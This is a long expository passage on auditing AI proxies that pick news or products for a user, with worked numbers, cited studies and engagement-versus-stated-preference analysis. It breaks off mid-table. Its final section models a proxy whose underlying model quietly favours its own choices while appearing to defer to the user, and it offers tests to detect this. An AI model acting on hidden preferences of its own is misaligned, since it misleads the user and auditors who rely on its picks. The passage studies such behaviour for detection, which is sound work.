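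In the earlier example, the film-star profile led the water-budget report by one point for a general reader, and Ana's personal terms, at full strength, moved the gap 1.8 points the other way. With weight w, the film star's lead is 1 − 1.8w, so the proxy switches to the report only when w exceeds 0.56. If σ²/τ² is 8, that takes more than ten choices. A reader with a milder preference for the report, whose own terms move the gap by 1.2, needs more than forty. A reader who prefers the film star needs none. (These figures assume that each reader's choices point to their true taste on average.)

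The method still works well for users as a group. Raj tested it on 1,394 people who had scored AI responses from 0 to 100. Converting the reward model's output to scores in the same way for everyone gave a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and the weighted mixture to 23.3. The mixture beat the separate fit for 77% of people, but Ana can't tell from these group results whether she is among the other 23%.

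Raj's method adjusts only for how each person uses the rating scale, by multiplying the reward model's score and adding a constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, this can't change which of two answers scores higher, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both with and without the adjustment. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that personalization greatly reduced prediction error while its product made the same picks for everybody.

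The pull towards the average weakens as a model gets more data about a person. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) predicted the last three yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers choosing among four brands. A model that treated all shoppers alike was right 47.6% of the time, and a standard model that weights personal data against the average was right 74.5% of the time. The second model's accuracy rose from 62% for shoppers with 5 to 10 recorded purchases to 95% for those with more than 40. Shoppers with long histories may also be more habitual, so the extra data probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

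Liu and Zhang argue that the weighting distorts estimates for atypical shoppers. A pretrained model for tabular data that does not use this weighting did better on shoppers with 11 to 20 purchases (80% against 69%). But five of the 98 shoppers accounted for about 91% of its overall advantage in predicted probabilities, and the median shopper's hit rate was the same with both models. One would expect this if the weighting hurts only unusual shoppers, though five people are not much evidence.

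Ignoring average taste altogether can be worse than relying on it. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a reward model trained only on one user's data did worse on a product-review task than one trained on the whole population.

### Running the proxy without the person

An auditor can find out how much of a match rate comes from Ana's data by running the proxy on the same menus without her profile, history or adapter. The auditor can then run it again with only her demographics, such as age, education and income. If the full proxy does no better than the version with only demographics, the rest of her data has not improved its accuracy.

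Peng and colleagues made both comparisons with their digital twins, whose records include 14 demographic answers each. The accuracy figures use partial credit, so they are not match rates:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

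Given a person's full record, the language model beats random answers by 11.9 points. It gets 10.5 of these points without any information about the person, and demographics add another 1.2. The rest of the record adds 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The full record does better when measured by correlation. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic twin might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. A proxy has a different task because it must put the options in the right order for one person.

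The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of their own humans (average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1). On 154 of 164 outcomes, they also varied less from person to person than human answers did. An auditor can run part of this check on Ana's proxy without asking her anything, by removing her profile and counting how often the proxy's picks change. If they rarely change, the profile has little effect on them.

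A tie with the demographic baseline doesn't mean demographics capture the person. Raj compared people's fitted rating adjustments with six characteristics, including age, gender, education and politics. Only one association remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. The adjustments describe rating habits more than taste, but they are real differences that a demographic profile would miss.

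Removing the profile can also make the baseline too weak. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a system around a three-billion-parameter language model to assign news articles to 15 categories, using six articles from each user's history. It was right 79.4% of the time with the history and 74.5% with the history hidden, but a version trained without histories from the start reached 77.1%. The history therefore added 2.3 points, and the rest of the drop occurred because the original system had never learned to work without one.

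### Swapping in someone else's profile

The *profile swap test* keeps the model and the menus fixed, replaces Ana's data with another person's, and scores the new picks against Ana's choices. If the proxy stores her taste in an adapter, the auditor has to swap the adapter as well as any text. *PRIME* (2025) swaps both, using replacement users at several levels of similarity, and reports that every accuracy measure fell.

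A fall is harder to interpret than it looks. Romanova and colleagues gave the same trained system histories from different sources:

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a version trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's own history with a random user's lowers the score by 10.1 points. Most of that drop comes from the wrong history misleading the system, since 7.9 of the points lie below the score of the version that never had a history. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of personalization than it appears, and it comes mainly from a change of topic. When the researchers supplied only the six category labels, with no article text, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points,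 or 86% of the original. With closely matched articles, the gap was 0.9 points.

Ana's interest in politics is part of her taste, so it is useful for her proxy to respond to topic. But she shares that interest with thousands of readers, so a swap with a sports fan reveals little about whether the proxy can tell which political stories she wants, and a swap with another politics reader reveals more.

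The auditor should replace Ana with someone who saw similar menus but did not necessarily make similar choices. If the replacement always chose as Ana did, the match rate would stay the same even with a perfectly faithful proxy. *Less Is Personal* (2026) likewise checks the balance of its matched records on variables observed before the user acted.

Whether the system saw the user during training also matters. In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues found that a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new people, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The system may have learned to recognize its training users without learning how to infer a taste from a history, but the experiment can't establish this. Ana would be a new user to a hypernetwork like the one described earlier, so a swap test on its training users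 could overstate how well it would work for her.

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models predict a person's judgments better from that person's own examples than from other people's. Trained annotators compared pairs of assistant replies and chose one or said they were neutral. The models then predicted each annotator's judgments from up to eight examples. Using the annotator's own examples instead of other people's raised accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. These gains are modest, but they are harder to attribute to a change of topic because all the annotators had done the same kind of task.

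Another test is to scramble the user's profile. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a model acting as evaluator preferred the unpersonalized response in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no user profile and 54.8% when it had the true one. With a scrambled profile, this shift was 57% smaller. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the match between user and profile matters, but the other 43% of the shift occurred with a profile that didn't match.

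### Scoring the menus where she departs from the majority

A more direct test is to collect other people's choices on Ana's menus and score the proxy only on the menus where she chose differently from most of them. A proxy that always picks the majority's choice would score zero.

A study by He and colleagues found that people departed from the consensus on 20.2% of harmlessness items and 23.3% of helpfulness items. On those items, the models correctly predicted the person's judgment 36.7% and 36.0% of the time. The researchers point out that no prediction based on the group could have matched these results. But picking at random among the three answers would have scored 33.3%, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem.

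Their second measure accounts for random picks. It is the rate at which the model departs from the majority when the person does, minus the rate when the person doesn't. The difference was 11.7 percentage points for harmlessness and 14.7 for helpfulness, and it would be zero for random picks. Proxy A in the opening example departs from the majority on 43% of the menus where Ana does and 10% of the others, a difference of 33 points. The difference for Proxy B is 52 points. So Proxy A does reflect something about Ana, even though coin flips would match more of her departures.

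The models may have picked up fairly crude patterns. On items with a clear consensus, they scored 49.0% for harmlessness and 52.7% for helpfulness. Always predicting the person's own most common answer scored 50.2% and 46.4%, and He and colleagues found no significant difference on either task. People chose neutral on 44% of harmlessness items, while models without personal examples did so at most 2.3% of the time, so learning that someone is often neutral would already help a great deal.

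Some of Ana's departures are also slips, which makes it a mistake to select and score menus using the same choices. Suppose her real favourite differs from the majority's on 25% of menus, and she picks her favourite 90% of the time. She will then depart from the majority on 30% of menus:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A quarter of this user's departures from the majority choice are slips, where she didn't pick her real favourite. A proxy that always picked her real favourite would match 75% of her departures and 96% of her other choices, so it would look biased towards the majority even though it wasn't.

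The remedy is to select the menus on one occasion and have Ana choose from them again on another. If her slips are independent, the ideal proxy now scores 90% on both groups of menus. The majority baseline rises from zero to 30% on the selected menus, because Ana returns to the popular option on most of the ones where she slipped.

To find 50 departures this way, Ana would have to choose from about 167 menus and then repeat 50 of them. Selecting menus on which other people disagree with one another needs fewer choices. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset about what people are willing to disclose, groups situations by how much people agree, and most models were less accurate where agreement was lowest. Ana's slips can't affect the selection because it doesn't use her choices. But always picking the popular option also works less well when people disagree, so the auditor still has to compare the proxy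 with this majority baseline on the same menus.

### Results for people with unusual tastes

A product can serve most users well and still fail nearly everyone whose taste is rare. An auditor with access to many users can report results for that group separately. *PAFO* (2026) does this with simulated users. It calculates how often other users share each user's preferences and treats the 15% of users with the lowest scores as the minority.

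In a related study, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 real users and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. They then compared the models' trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the users' actual scores.

When GPT-4 estimated users' openness to experience from their posts, its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. But the error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. The median user in this sample scored 4.25, so a model that assumes people are open will usually be nearly right. Two smaller models given no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly better than GPT-4's.

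Across the traits, predictions for people at the extremes often drifted towards typical answers, and more text did not reliably help. The models were older, and each extreme group had only about thirty people. The slip problem may also explain part of the pattern, since someone who scores very low on one questionnaire would probably score a little higher on a second.

He and colleagues found that the more often a person disagreed with other annotators, the less accurately the models predicted that person (correlations of −0.46 and −0.68). But personalization can still greatly improve predictions for someone the models predict poorly. For one annotator on the harmlessness task, average accuracy rose from 12% without personal examples to 53% with them, while for another it fell from 63% to 52%. The average gain on that task was 2.8 points, far from either person's change. An auditor should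 therefore report each user's gain over the no-profile baseline as well as each user's match rate.

Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views.

### Whether small size is the obstacle

If proxies fall back on majority taste because they are small, the solution is a larger model. Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues described earlier, appears relevant to this. On its 2,830 pairs of answers, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score in any subject, 75.94%. A general reward model with one billion parameters scored between 62% and 71%, depending on the subject. Five eight-billion-parameter models tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%.

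The main runs supplied no user profile, so these results don't show that personalized models are worse at learning a person's taste. Ma and colleagues also had to adapt methods that normally learn from several questions per user, because the benchmark has only one. When they added profiles to the five tuned models, scores rose in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the highest was 70.5%. Pasting raw profiles into the general reward models made those models worse.

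The answers are another limitation. Gemini-3-Flash, the top scorer, also wrote both answers in every pair. Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, so a model could often choose correctly by judging general quality. Simple classifiers using only style features reached 61% to 65%. The 75.94% is therefore best read as a high baseline for choosing without a user profile. Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% when given the user's actual criteria, so the main thing the models lacked was information about the user.

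Comparisons of size within one method also suggest that larger models add little. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters improved accuracy by 0.7%. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used models of 1 million and 30 million parameters to choose among 64 candidate texts for a user. The two performed almost equally well, and the larger achieved 45% to 94% of the improvement from a tuned model of 8 billion parameters. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, reward models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters correlated at about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized responses, comparable to much larger language models acting as judges.

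A correlation of 0.3 is poor for a model of any size, though. When a large and a small model both perform about as well as they could without the person's data, their similar scores don't show that the small one is good enough.

Model size may matter more for a proxy that reads a written profile. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each user's true personality scores instead of the user's posts. GPT-4's answers fit these scores across the whole range of extraversion and neuroticism. The three models with seven or eight billion parameters stayed much closer to typical answers for at least some of the people with extreme scores.

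A proxy that scores options with a few fitted weights avoids this difficulty. The standard model in the yogurt study described each shopper with a few numbers and still predicted 95% of purchases when it had more than 40 earlier purchases to learn from. But those shoppers chose among the same four brands every time. Ana sees new articles every morning, so her proxy also needs a description of each article that includes whatever she cares about, and a very small model could still describe them poorly.

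## Separating a person's interests from engagement

Suppose the news platform often offers Ana a film-star profile next to a report on city politics, and her proxy can forward only one to her. She sees 60 of 100 such menus over breakfast and clicks the report on 54 of them. She sees the other 40 late at night and clicks the profile on 30 of them. When someone asks her the next day, she always says she would rather have had the report.

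A proxy fitted to her clicks and the time of day picks the report in the morning and the profile at night. A second proxy always picks the report.

| Proxy | Match with Ana's clicks | Match with her next-day answers |
|---|---|---|
| Report in the morning, profile at night | 84% | 60% |
| Always the report | 64% | 100% |

The first proxy would pass every test described so far. Ana's late-night reading is a stable habit, so her retest agreement is high. The habit is also specific to her, so swapping in another reader's data would lower the match rate. Even the result of a blind spot-check would depend on the hour, because at eleven at night she would choose the film star again.

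In economists' terms, the first proxy fits Ana's *revealed preference* (what her choices imply she wants), and the second fits her *stated preference* (what she says she wants).

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision makers, an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead. In their model, the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones.

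The user reads items one after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average, and reading it uses time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item the interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing, but the user may keep reading anyway, because after each item the impulsive self takes over with probability p and goes on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", and their comparison is with a bowl of potato chips that a guest keeps eating from without wanting more. On average:

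items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the reading the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the reading after that, when each item subtracts W and adds nothing. The reflective self anticipates both and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8 for Ana, so she wants to read five articles and gains 2 from each. If the platform makes its articles more moreish and changes nothing else, this happens:

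| Moreishness (p) | Articles read | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Her reading peaks at 15 articles, when p is about 0.91 and her benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that reading always peaks at zero benefit when moreishness is the only thing that varies. Her sessions would get steadily longer until she quit, so anyone tracking their length would see improvement.

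Ana could also read for the same amount of time and benefit more, so session length alone doesn't show how much she benefits. If p were 0 and q were 8/9, she would again read nine articles, but her benefit would be 18 instead of 6.

Pull is not always bad, since gripping articles are often better. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p, Ana's benefit peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55, which is more than she gets from articles with no pull. Reading time peaks at a much higher p, when she reads nearly 20 articles and her benefit is again zero. A proxy that removed everything tempting would therefore also deprive her of some benefit.

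Engagement is a good guide to a person's interests when no content is very moreish and all items are worth roughly the same. Kettle listings may meet the first condition, but hardly the second. When engagement misleads, the cause is either higher moreishness or content that holds a person's interest longer but gives less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

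The platform in this model is designed to make users happy. It fails because it has data only on their behaviour, so a proxy whose maker sells no advertising has the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in re-ranking a feed on the user's behalf would also have to favour engagement unless it had other information. A proxy that passes on exactly five articles limits how long Ana reads, but all five can still be the kind that kept her up last night.

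The auditor can also base a test on the model by asking Ana how many articles she wanted to read and comparing this with how many she read. If she wanted 5 and read 14, the excess is 9, which implies a moreishness of 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. The excess is useful for diagnosis but is a poor target to minimize, because it is zero for someone who never opens the app. The auditor can also ask how satisfied she was after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests that the articles are valuable but hard to stop reading.

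### Evidence from social media feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

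The engagement ranking scored slightly higher than time order on readers' stated preferences across all posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but lower on political posts (by 0.18). The political posts it selected expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its posts in general left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time came with almost no gain in stated preference overall and a loss on politics.

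These differences in stated preference are small, so a proxy trained on engagement may still be useful. But the overall result suggests that an auditor should report results by subject, because a proxy could look fine on average and do worst on city politics, the subject Ana cares about most.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of engagement are to blame for that misalignment. In September and October 2024, the researchers studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and a language model scored how strongly posts expressed each one. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's algorithmically selected "For You"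 feed.

They compared rankings of the 19 values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. The posts of the accounts people followed agreed moderately with their stated values, at 0.30, and the two parties did not differ. The algorithm's selection from those posts leaned the other way:

| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
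|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost and like what fits their values, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. According to code Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm counts their replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

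The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of the actions (6.8%) were replies. The study was observational, and a replication found slightly positive alignment for Republicans (0.04). The amplification scores also appear to describe what the algorithm favoured in general, so they are weak evidence of how well it personalized each feed.

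X has since changed the ranking, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. In a comment reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing posts meant to enrage them. He said that giving more weight to replies on friends' posts had cut the problem by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but his account fits the proposed loop.

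The table suggests that the choice of signal matters a great deal for a proxy. A proxy fitted to Ana's reposts would probably be closer to her stated values than one fitted to her replies, even though both count as engagement. The study did not measure clicks or viewing time separately, so it doesn't show how they compare. People in the study also thought the feed matched their values better than it did, which is another reason not to rely on Ana's own opinion of her proxy.

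One alternative is to rank by stated values directly. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 values and a simple weighted sum:

score of a post = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Each v, from 0 to 6, is a language model's rating of how strongly the post expresses a value. Each w, from −1 to 1, is how much more or less of that value the user wants. If Ana gives the safety of society a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5, a post rated 4 for safety and 2 for reputation scores 4 − 1 = 3.

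In the first experiment of one study, 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from their own Twitter posts. Twitter's algorithm had ranked one feed, and the researchers had ranked the other by a value the person held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 100% when the value was preserving nature, but only 47% when it was not upsetting others.

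In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that recognition fell from 72.6% with one active value to 61.5% with several. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to Twitter's order, with an average correlation of 0.06. A random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so this figure doesn't show that the new feeds were better.

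Recognition is a modest standard, since Ana could recognize a feed full of tolerance and still find it dull. But it is a useful minimum for a proxy that takes written instructions. If she can't tell the picks that match her instructions from those that don't, the instructions probably have little effect.

### Predicting what people ideally want to read

The feed studies audit platforms, which serve millions of people and have revenue to protect. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment much closer to a personal proxy, in which small models chose one article for one person.

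The researchers had 898 people respond to 52 posts of news articles by marking which they would read now and which they would save for later. They also had them rate how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers then trained two sets of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Both sets used a person's responses to 42 articles to predict that person's interest in ten others. One set predicted actual preferences and the other predicted ideal ones.

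In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 articles and then received a recommendation from one set of models or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The more interesting comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models would have recommended different articles:

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
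|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

An auditor who scored these models by how often people chose their picks would score the first set 12 points higher. Afterwards, people mostly rated the other set's picks higher, except on enjoyment. Everyone read the recommended article regardless of what they had chosen, so these later ratings don't come only from people who were already interested in it.

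The ideal-preference models did not need new users to state their ideals, which is encouraging for small proxies. They inferred those ideals from the same responses the other models used, drawing on what the 898 earlier participants had said about their own. A proxy's maker could do something similar by asking a modest number of people both questions. The inference would then depend on Ana resembling those people, so the problem with unusual tastes would apply here too.

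Each person received one recommendation from a pool of ten articles, in one sitting. Someone who feels better off after reading one personal-finance article may not want such articles every morning for a year.

### The case against trusting what people say

If clicks mislead, an auditor might simply treat Ana's statements as the truth. There are several reasons not to.

People may report the preferences they think they ought to have. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as usual, then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much of that kind of content they wanted in an ideal feed. High-quality sources received significantly more coins than low-quality ones but no more reactions.

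That pattern is consistent with a conflict between impulse and reflection, but also with young people knowing which answer sounds better. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who didn't have one.

To reduce the pressure to look good, Kim and colleagues next had participants arrange a feed for an invented person, choosing from 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed even less than random selections did, and they favoured reliable sources. But participants choosing for somebody else may go by what they think people in general should read. Ana might put the water budget at the top of a stranger's feed and still want the film star in her own.

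Ana may also sincerely hold an ideal that she doesn't want anyone to enforce. Khambatta and colleagues' figures suggest that some people do. Participants could read the recommended article or one drawn at random from a set of ten, and 60% of those offered their predicted ideal article chose the random one. Prediction errors must explain some of these refusals, but many people who later said that such an article had left them better off had not wanted it when they had the choice.

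Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self is right, so the model doesn't settle this. Late-night celebrity news might be a good way for Ana to rest, and her regret the next day might come more from her opinion of celebrity news than from any harm it did her.

Stated preferences don't have to be all or nothing, which partly answers this objection. If Ana divides ten coins among topics, she can give celebrity news one coin, whereas a yes-or-no question would push her towards banning or endorsing it. The auditor can also ask her before she reads, straight afterwards and the next day. If she says right after reading that she feels rested, and regrets the profile only when asked about her ideals, that is a reason to keep some of it.

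Some people have no settled preference to report. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought many users don't have a strong preference, and another thought people might lean liberal on some days and not on others. The comparison of written prompts with past lottery choices suggested that people also struggle to put their preferences into words. Asking Ana about every article would avoid the need for a general statement, but would take more of her time than the proxy saves.

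Milli and colleagues used participants' answers to build a third timeline, which kept the ten posts each person most wanted out of the same roughly twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein also worries that ranking by values could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

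Two findings weaken this objection. In Kim and colleagues' study, the feeds people arranged had about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked one, though the inventory was politically mixed by design and participants were choosing for somebody else. Milli and colleagues allowed only three answers (yes, indifferent and no), which left many posts tied. When they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards political opponents, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise.

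The purpose of the audit determines whether a feed that matches the user's views counts as a failure. If Ana wants to read only people she agrees with, a proxy that gives her this serves her interests, whatever its effect on public debate. It fails her if she has asked to hear from both sides but it shows her only the side her ratings suggest she enjoys.

### Combining several signals

Since every signal has faults, an auditor might collect several and look for what they have in common. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, worked out when this can succeed. (A "proxy" in their title is a signal such as a rating or a click, and not a model that chooses for someone.) Their results concern how much a feature, such as an article's topic, raises or lowers a person's preference for an option. Each signal k gives an estimate:

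estimate from signal k = θ + bias of signal k

Here θ is the feature's real effect, which nobody observes. If Ana's clicks suggest that a celebrity topic raises her preference by 0.5, then θ may be 0.5 with no bias, or −0.2 with a bias of 0.7 from late-night impulse. Both produce the same clicks, so collecting more clicks can't distinguish them. The paper's first theorem is that a single signal can't identify the preference behind it unless something else limits the bias.

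The second theorem is about the median, the middle value when the estimates are in order. If more than half of the signals are free of bias, the median equals θ, however wrong the others are. If half or more may be biased, no method can guarantee finding θ. The median is therefore still correct if one of three signals is biased, or two of five. With only two signals, even one biased signal is too many, because there is no way to tell which is wrong when they disagree.

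Suppose an auditor has three estimates of how a celebrity topic affects Ana's preference:

| Signal | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Clicks | +0.50 |
| Ratings | −0.15 |
| Written instructions | −0.25 |

The mean is +0.03 and the median is −0.15. θ might be −0.2, with impulse biasing the clicks and the other two signals off by only 0.05. The median is then nearly right, but the mean has the wrong sign. θ might instead be +0.5, with Ana enjoying celebrity news but being embarrassed about it, which has biased her ratings and instructions. In that case, the clicks are exactly right and the median is badly wrong.

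The auditor can see the same three numbers whether or not most of the signals are unbiased. Ratings and instructions can agree in either case, so their agreement doesn't show that most of the signals are unbiased. The auditor needs other evidence for that, such as a study that checked the signals against a better measure.

Zhang and colleagues propose that auditors state their assumptions and list every value of θ that fits them. Suppose an unbiased signal may be off by up to 0.1. If at most one signal is biased, at least two of the estimates must lie within 0.1 of θ, which leaves only values from −0.25 to −0.15. All are negative, so the auditor can say that a celebrity topic puts Ana off. If two signals may be biased, θ could lie between −0.35 and −0.05 or between 0.4 and 0.6, so the auditor should decline to say which way the effect goes.

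The theorem does not require the signals to be independent, but shared causes of bias make a majority of unbiased signals less likely. If each of three signals is unbiased 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are unbiased about 90% of the time. If they are always biased together, the probability falls to 80%. The signals must also be converted to a common scale, which requires outside evidence. Without that evidence, a majority of unbiased signals still gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

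In simulations with five signals, two of them biased, the median gave an irrelevant feature about 5% or 6% as much weight as the features that mattered. With three biased signals, it gave the irrelevant feature more weight than those features. With no biased signals, the plain mean was somewhat more accurate than the median.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Amazon customers who reviewed CDs and vinyl records. The three signals were the customers' later behaviour and two profiles of them, written by different language models. The researchers compared the direction of each effect with a benchmark based on still later ratings. The median of the signals disagreed with the benchmark 6.5% to 13% less often than behaviour alone did, depending on the genre, but the benchmark was a weak predictor. When the researchers allowed for one biased signal, the method gave a definite direction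 in at most 0.16% of cases and abstained in the rest.

Both language models had read the same purchase history, so anything misleading in it could have affected both profiles. Ana's proxy could easily have the same weakness. A bored hour at midnight can distort her clicks, viewing time and replies together, so they are not three independent signals, and a profile that a language model writes from her clicks adds no independent evidence. Her wish to seem serious may distort both her ratings and her instructions. A better third signal would have a different fault, such as what she chooses at breakfast to read that night, or what she would pay to keep a kind of article in her feed.

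When no outside evidence supports the assumption of an unbiased majority, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how far the signals agree without presenting the result as the person's preference. For the proxy that picks the film star at night, this means reporting two match rates, 84% against Ana's clicks and 60% against her next-day answers.

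## Detecting preferences of the proxy's own

Ana needs a kettle, and three sellers send in listings. She likes the steel kettle twice as much as the plastic one or the glass one. The general model inside her proxy leans towards the glass kettle, perhaps because its training data contained a lot of praise for the brand. Nobody put this leaning into her profile. (A model's "preference" here means a stable pattern in what it picks. It implies nothing about whether the model wants anything.)

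Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, offers a way to find such a leaning in the picks themselves. It starts from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, under which a person picks each option in proportion to its utility:

P(x from menu S) = u(x) / u(S)

Here u(x) is a positive number that measures how much the person likes option x, and u(S) is the total for menu S. If the steel kettle has a utility of 2 and the others 1 each, Ana picks steel half the time. On menus of two options, this is the Bradley–Terry rule that reward models use, with u(x) equal to exp(r(x)).

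In Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model, the proxy follows Ana's rule with probability α. The rest of the time it follows a rule of the same kind with its own utilities, v:

P_proxy(x from S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S)

Suppose v is 1 for steel, 1 for plastic and 4 for glass, and α is 0.7:

| Kettle | Ana's rule | The model's own rule | The proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 50% | 16.7% | 40% |
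| Plastic | 25% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Glass | 25% | 66.7% | 37.5% |

Steel still comes first, so Ana may not notice that the proxy picks glass half as often again as she would.

### Alignment and compliance

Suleymanov calls α the proxy's *compliance*, meaning how often it defers to Ana. *Alignment* is how similar u and v are. A fully compliant proxy and a fully aligned one make the same picks, so an auditor can't use match rates to tell them apart.

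The difference appears if deference weakens, for example after a model update. If α falls from 1 to 0.7, the misaligned proxy in the table picks glass 37.5% of the time instead of 25%, and at an α of 0.3 it picks glass 54% of the time. A proxy whose own utilities match Ana's picks steel half the time at any α.

This matters for how a maker builds the proxy. A general model that reads a written profile has the same v for all its users, so it can be aligned only with people whose preferences happen to match v, and everyone else depends on its compliance. Fitting an adapter to Ana might change v, or it might only teach the model to defer more often.

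### The added-option test

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Ana's odds of picking steel over plastic are 2 to 1 whether or not the glass kettle is there, and the model's own odds are 1 to 1 either way. The proxy's odds change:

| Menu | Steel | Plastic | Odds of steel over plastic |
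|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and plastic | 61.7% | 38.3% | 1.61 |
| Steel, plastic and glass | 40% | 22.5% | 1.78 |

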